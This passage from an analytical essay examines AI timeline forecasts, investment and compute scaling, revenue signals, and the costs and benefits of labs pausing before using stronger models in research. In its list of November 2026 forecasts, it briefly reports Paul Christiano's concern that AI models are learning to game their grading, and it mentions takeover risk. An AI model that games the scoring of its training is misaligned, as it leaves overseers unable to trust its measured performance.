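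Algorithms may also improve more slowly when spending stalls, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The last column of this table assumes that algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Spending keeps growing | Spending stays flat | Spending flat, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.0 years | 6.3 years | 12.1 years |
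| 3 times | 2.6 years | 4.6 years | 10.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.8 years | 2.6 years | 7.1 years |
| 50 times | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | 5.0 years |

The assumption in the last column comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They forecast AI agents' "time horizon", which is the length of software task the agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, it depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as computing for experiments allows. Halving the growth of compute therefore also halves the growth of the time horizon.

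Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model forecasts that AI able to do month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

The evidence for the model is decent but limited. Whitfill and his co-authors compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers had used the same algorithms with different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest amounts of compute. The researchers don't consider this decisive. Their OpenAI projections also date from 2025, and the big data center builders have since expanded their plans.

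There is some evidence against the last column, too. Epoch AI notes that AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better training data. Flat spending would therefore most likely give a result between the last two columns. That range is wide, running from 4.6 to 10.3 years in the row for 3 times a year.

A slowdown could begin without a crash. Since 2020 labs have lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects runs to stop lengthening at around nine months, probably by 2027. Unless labs make up for it with more chips, training compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, and the 2.6 years would become 2.9.

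### Investors in the models

Most timeline models need a figure for future investment. Some calculate how much investors ought to spend, and others take a spending forecast from an outside source.

The GATE model calculates how much to invest in AI. In the model, investment buys effective compute, and more compute lets AI do a larger share of work tasks. The economy then grows, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses each year's investment so that households can consume as much as possible over time. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the standard settings, the best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output.

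The GATE paper explains this figure with the global wage bill. Employers worldwide pay workers about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of that. GATE therefore contains a wage-based estimate in which exposure and adoption both approach 1. It leaves out the price ratio because its planner counts every dollar that automation saves, whoever gets it. A real investor receives only what customers pay. At the support example's price ratio of 0.17, sellers would collect about $8.5 trillion of the $50 trillion, which would make building at the planner's pace far less attractive.

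GATE has optional settings that make investors more cautious. One allows for AI developers capturing only part of the value of their research, but it hardly changes first-year investment. It seems to apply to research spending and not to chips and data centers, so it doesn't fully correct for a low price ratio. Another setting makes investors unsure whether AI can ever do more than 30% of tasks. With both switched on, first-year investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%. The five largest builders' capital spending for 2026 is about 0.6% of world output.

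Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. They treat it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they also think the model's forecast of 23% world growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely. When Epoch AI announced *GATE* (2025), it warned readers not to treat the model's results as precise predictions. That warning seems right, because the model is useful for showing how investment and automation reinforce each other but not for predicting what investors will do.

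Another Epoch AI essay, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, gives a more realistic account of investors. It calls the $25 trillion dubious and argues that investors will scale up in steps, checking the returns each time. Each step takes longer than the last. A lab can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but building a large data center takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year of waiting, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. So far the delay hasn't appeared in the biggest projects. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

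The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, uses an outside forecast of spending. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and the number of human researchers follow paths that the forecasters chose in advance, and growth in both slows as chips, power and investors' money run short. This slowdown added about a year to the forecast of when AI can do all of a lab's coding, a fairly small part of the five-year difference between this model and the group's previous one. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, handles money in the same way, with compute as an input.

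The AI Futures Project's latest update, from mid-2026, relies most on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the labs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts uplift at 2 and expects the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, to double every five months. He thinks a lab would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI once uplift reaches about 20. The project calls such an AI an Automated Coder. At the rate he expects, the gain would rise from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

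That calculation includes no dollar figures, but spending affects its five-month doubling time. If a funding squeeze made each doubling take ten months, the wait would be three and a half years. The update also says that the model's compute inputs date from December 2025, before builders raised their plans, and that the forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows down.

The forecasts change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

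### Revenue as a sign of ability

The AI Futures Project also uses revenue as evidence of how capable AI is. Its December 2025 post included a simple extrapolation: frontier AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and if that revenue kept multiplying by 4.1 each year, it would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this method only a little weight, partly because nobody knows what level of revenue would mean that AI can do nearly everything.

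The price ratio gives part of the answer, because at a lower ratio the same revenue represents more work by AI. If AI did all the world's paid work at a price ratio of 0.17, its sellers would collect only about $10 trillion of a $60 trillion wage bill. The same extrapolation reaches $10 trillion in the spring of 2030, more than a year and a half before it reaches $60 trillion.

Revenue is therefore a risky measure of progress in a price war, because it could stall while AI keeps improving. The December post said that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would point to shorter timelines, and growth of twofold or less to longer ones. By the end of October, the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI had already risen about 4.5-fold, from $29 billion to $130 billion. If prices had been half as high and usage the same, the total would have been $65 billion, a 2.2-fold rise, close to the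 growth that the post linked to longer timelines.

### Expecting too much and expecting too little

A lab that expects a huge market signs large computing contracts, then needs revenue from new models to pay for them. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from its newest models, so it has a strong reason to release the next one quickly. Its rivals face the same pressure, which makes all of these companies reluctant to spend time on safety testing.

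If the market then disappoints, investors may invest less. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies could sharply cut investment if it fails to generate revenue, and progress would then depend more on better algorithms. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecasting essay, argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then.

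A crash could cut safety work by a larger percentage than total spending. Suppose a lab spends $40 billion a year on computing: 45% to serve customers, 50% on research and 5% on safety. Investors force it to cut $12 billion. The lab protects the $18 billion that earns revenue, so the remaining $22 billion falls to $10 billion. If research and safety share the cut in proportion, safety drops from $2 billion to about $0.9 billion, a 55% cut, while the total budget falls by 30%. Research also shrinks by 55%, giving the world more time to prepare, so the crash might still make the world safer for a few years. But the chips would still exist, and if a glut halved their rental price, a lab could buy as much extra computing per dollar as it would normally gain from 1.7 years of chip progress.

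A crash would also affect what people believe about AI timelines. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, put the chance of this at about 6%. If the date passes and share prices fall in the same year, many people will conclude that all short timelines were sales talk. They would be wrong, because a missed date in 2027 is little evidence about whether powerful AI will arrive by 2029, and share prices can fall because of competition.

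*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that it is risky to base security plans on the hope that investment or progress will stall. Benjamin Todd's review of recent forecasts gives this some support, because it found that almost every group had guessed too low. Suppose a government needs three years to pass a law, hire engineers and design tests for a new class of models. If it plans for the ten-year path in the table and AI follows the 2.6-year path, it will not be ready in time. If it prepares now and progress turns out to be slow, it will have paid the engineers' salaries early and may have to rewrite rules that no longer fit. Preparing too early looks like the much smaller mistake, although a government that raises the alarm too often may be ignored when the danger is real.

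### Automated research inside a few labs

All this may matter less than it seems, because AI could become dangerous without replacing many workers. A few labs could automate their own research, use the result to build better AI, and repeat the process. This could happen while insurers and law firms were still debating AI purchases and the adoption share was, say, 5%.

The labs are openly trying to do this. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of a progress account Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Lines of code are a generous measure, since more code isn't always more progress. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave odds of more than 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end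 of 2028.

According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in Anthropic's filing to investors is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The filing mentions existential risk only briefly, though the leaked draft that Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* referred to "existential risks to humanity".

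Three prominent forecasts from November 2026 show how little the danger depends on the labor market:

- Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores and that they are learning to game the grading.
- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change.
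- The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate on Patel's podcast, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Erdil's answer is the most useful for planners because it separates how fast the economy will automate from how likely something drastic is in the near term. Someone can expect slow automation and still see a one-in-five chance of something drastic within about two years.

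Money still matters if AI research needs a lot of computing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected the leading lab to use only 5% to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers and about 35% to run their experiments. Adding AI researchers would not help much if they all had to wait for the same chips. Whitfill's model assumes that computing is the only limit, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

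Nobody has settled whether that assumption is right. Estimates of how well research effort turns into better software fall on both sides of the threshold above which each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Some of the biggest advances in algorithms helped more at larger scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at a small scale and 26 times less at thirty times that scale. A lab with fixed compute would miss part of such gains. In the AI Futures Project's median case from December 2025, better research judgment alone does not set off an explosion, but it does in 38% of the project's simulations. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* includes a July 2026 report that millions of automated researchers could still face delays, because they can't do all of the work in parallel.

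Even if computing is the limit, the labs may already have enough money. The International AI Safety Report put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, and of a next-generation run at $1 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic's cash in June plus the proceeds of its public offering came to $213 billion. With no revenue, that would pay for computing for about five years at its third-quarter rate of spending, or for more than three years at the $63 billion a year that its largest contracts require.

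The objection is mostly right about the next two or three years, because a collapse in AI revenue would not stop a well-funded lab from trying to automate its research by 2028. The objection is weaker for the 2030s, because a lab that fails with its current funding would need investors to pay for another tenfold increase in spending, and they would want evidence of a market.

### What a wait would cost

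In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that it won't slow down on its own, because the rest of the industry has to slow down too.

Fixed contracts are less of an obstacle to waiting than they seem, because existing models would keep bringing in revenue. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX could reach $3.1 billion a month, so $6 billion to $9 billion could come due during the wait. At October's run rate of $80 billion, those models would bring in $13 billion to $20 billion over the same period, more than twice the SpaceX bill. Meanwhile, the chips could serve customers or run safety experiments. Anthropic was so short of capacity in the third quarter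 that freeing some of it might have raised sales.

The larger cost is delayed growth. Suppose sales are $20 billion a quarter and better models would raise them by 30% each quarter. Under the table's assumptions, a 90-day wait stops that growth for one quarter. If only Anthropic waits, it also loses a fifth of its sales to rivals.

| Anthropic's revenue, billions of dollars | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Year |
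|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 20 | 26 | 34 | 44 | 124 |
| Every lab waits | 20 | 20 | 26 | 34 | 100 |
| Only Anthropic waits | 20 | 16 | 21 | 27 | 84 |

Waiting together costs $24 billion in the first year, and waiting alone costs $40 billion. Both figures are probably too high, because Amodei's wait limits the use of a new model for research, and a lab might still be able to sell it. For shareholders who want 10% a year, delaying all future income by a quarter lowers the company's value by about 2.4%, or $35 billion at the offering price. Ordinary news moves the share price by more than that in a day.

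The safety benefit of the wait is harder to estimate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a 12-month pause at the start of the period in which AI overtakes top human experts. It assumes that safety research removes 8.3% of the later danger each month. At that rate, 60 to 90 days would remove 16% to 23%. The paper chose the 8.3% rate to reproduce a 40% probability of catastrophe taken from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the rate is not a measurement.

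The paper also assumes that compute stays constant during its pause, but suppliers would keep delivering chips under existing contracts. A lab whose training compute grows fivefold a year would have 30% to 50% more after a 60- to 90-day pause, so its next model could be a bigger jump than planned. A rule that delays research but not chip deliveries would therefore lose part of its benefit.

Fixed payments are a much bigger problem for a long pause. Anthropic's four largest contracts will cost about $100 billion a year once they are running in full, if SpaceX charges its maximum. Sales frozen at $80 billion would not cover that. Anthropic could cancel most of the SpaceX capacity with 90 days' notice and draw on its cash for the rest. Its suppliers have less flexibility because some of them have borrowed on the expectation that AI revenue will keep growing. They would have a strong reason to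 lobby against any pause that lasted a year.

### What planners can measure instead

Safety planners need to know how much computing the labs will have, how the labs will use it, and how much AI already speeds up the labs' research, but not whether the AI market is $3 trillion or $30 trillion.

Data center construction gives fairly good notice of how much compute will be available. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so the largest sites of 2028 are already under construction. The biggest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Labs can also spread a training run over several sites, so the largest site doesn't strictly limit the size of a run. Still, planners will probably forecast compute better by tracking data center construction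 than by starting from an estimate of the total addressable market.

Coding uplift is the best available sign of automated research, but current estimates of it differ widely. METR measured a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a trial, which it considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Responses to an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 averaged 4 times, but employees may overrate their own company's product. In Kokotajlo's simple calculation, starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 adds almost a year, and starting from 4 removes about eight months. Regular trials at the labs, with outsiders checking the results, would narrow the range of estimates faster than any market study.

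Planners also need to know how labs divide their compute between customers and research, which the labs don't publish regularly. AI 2027 forecast that the leading lab would shift compute from outside customers to its own research as automation took hold. A lab that did this would sell less, and its revenue growth would slow. Investors would probably read the slowdown as weak demand, just when safety planners had the most reason to worry.
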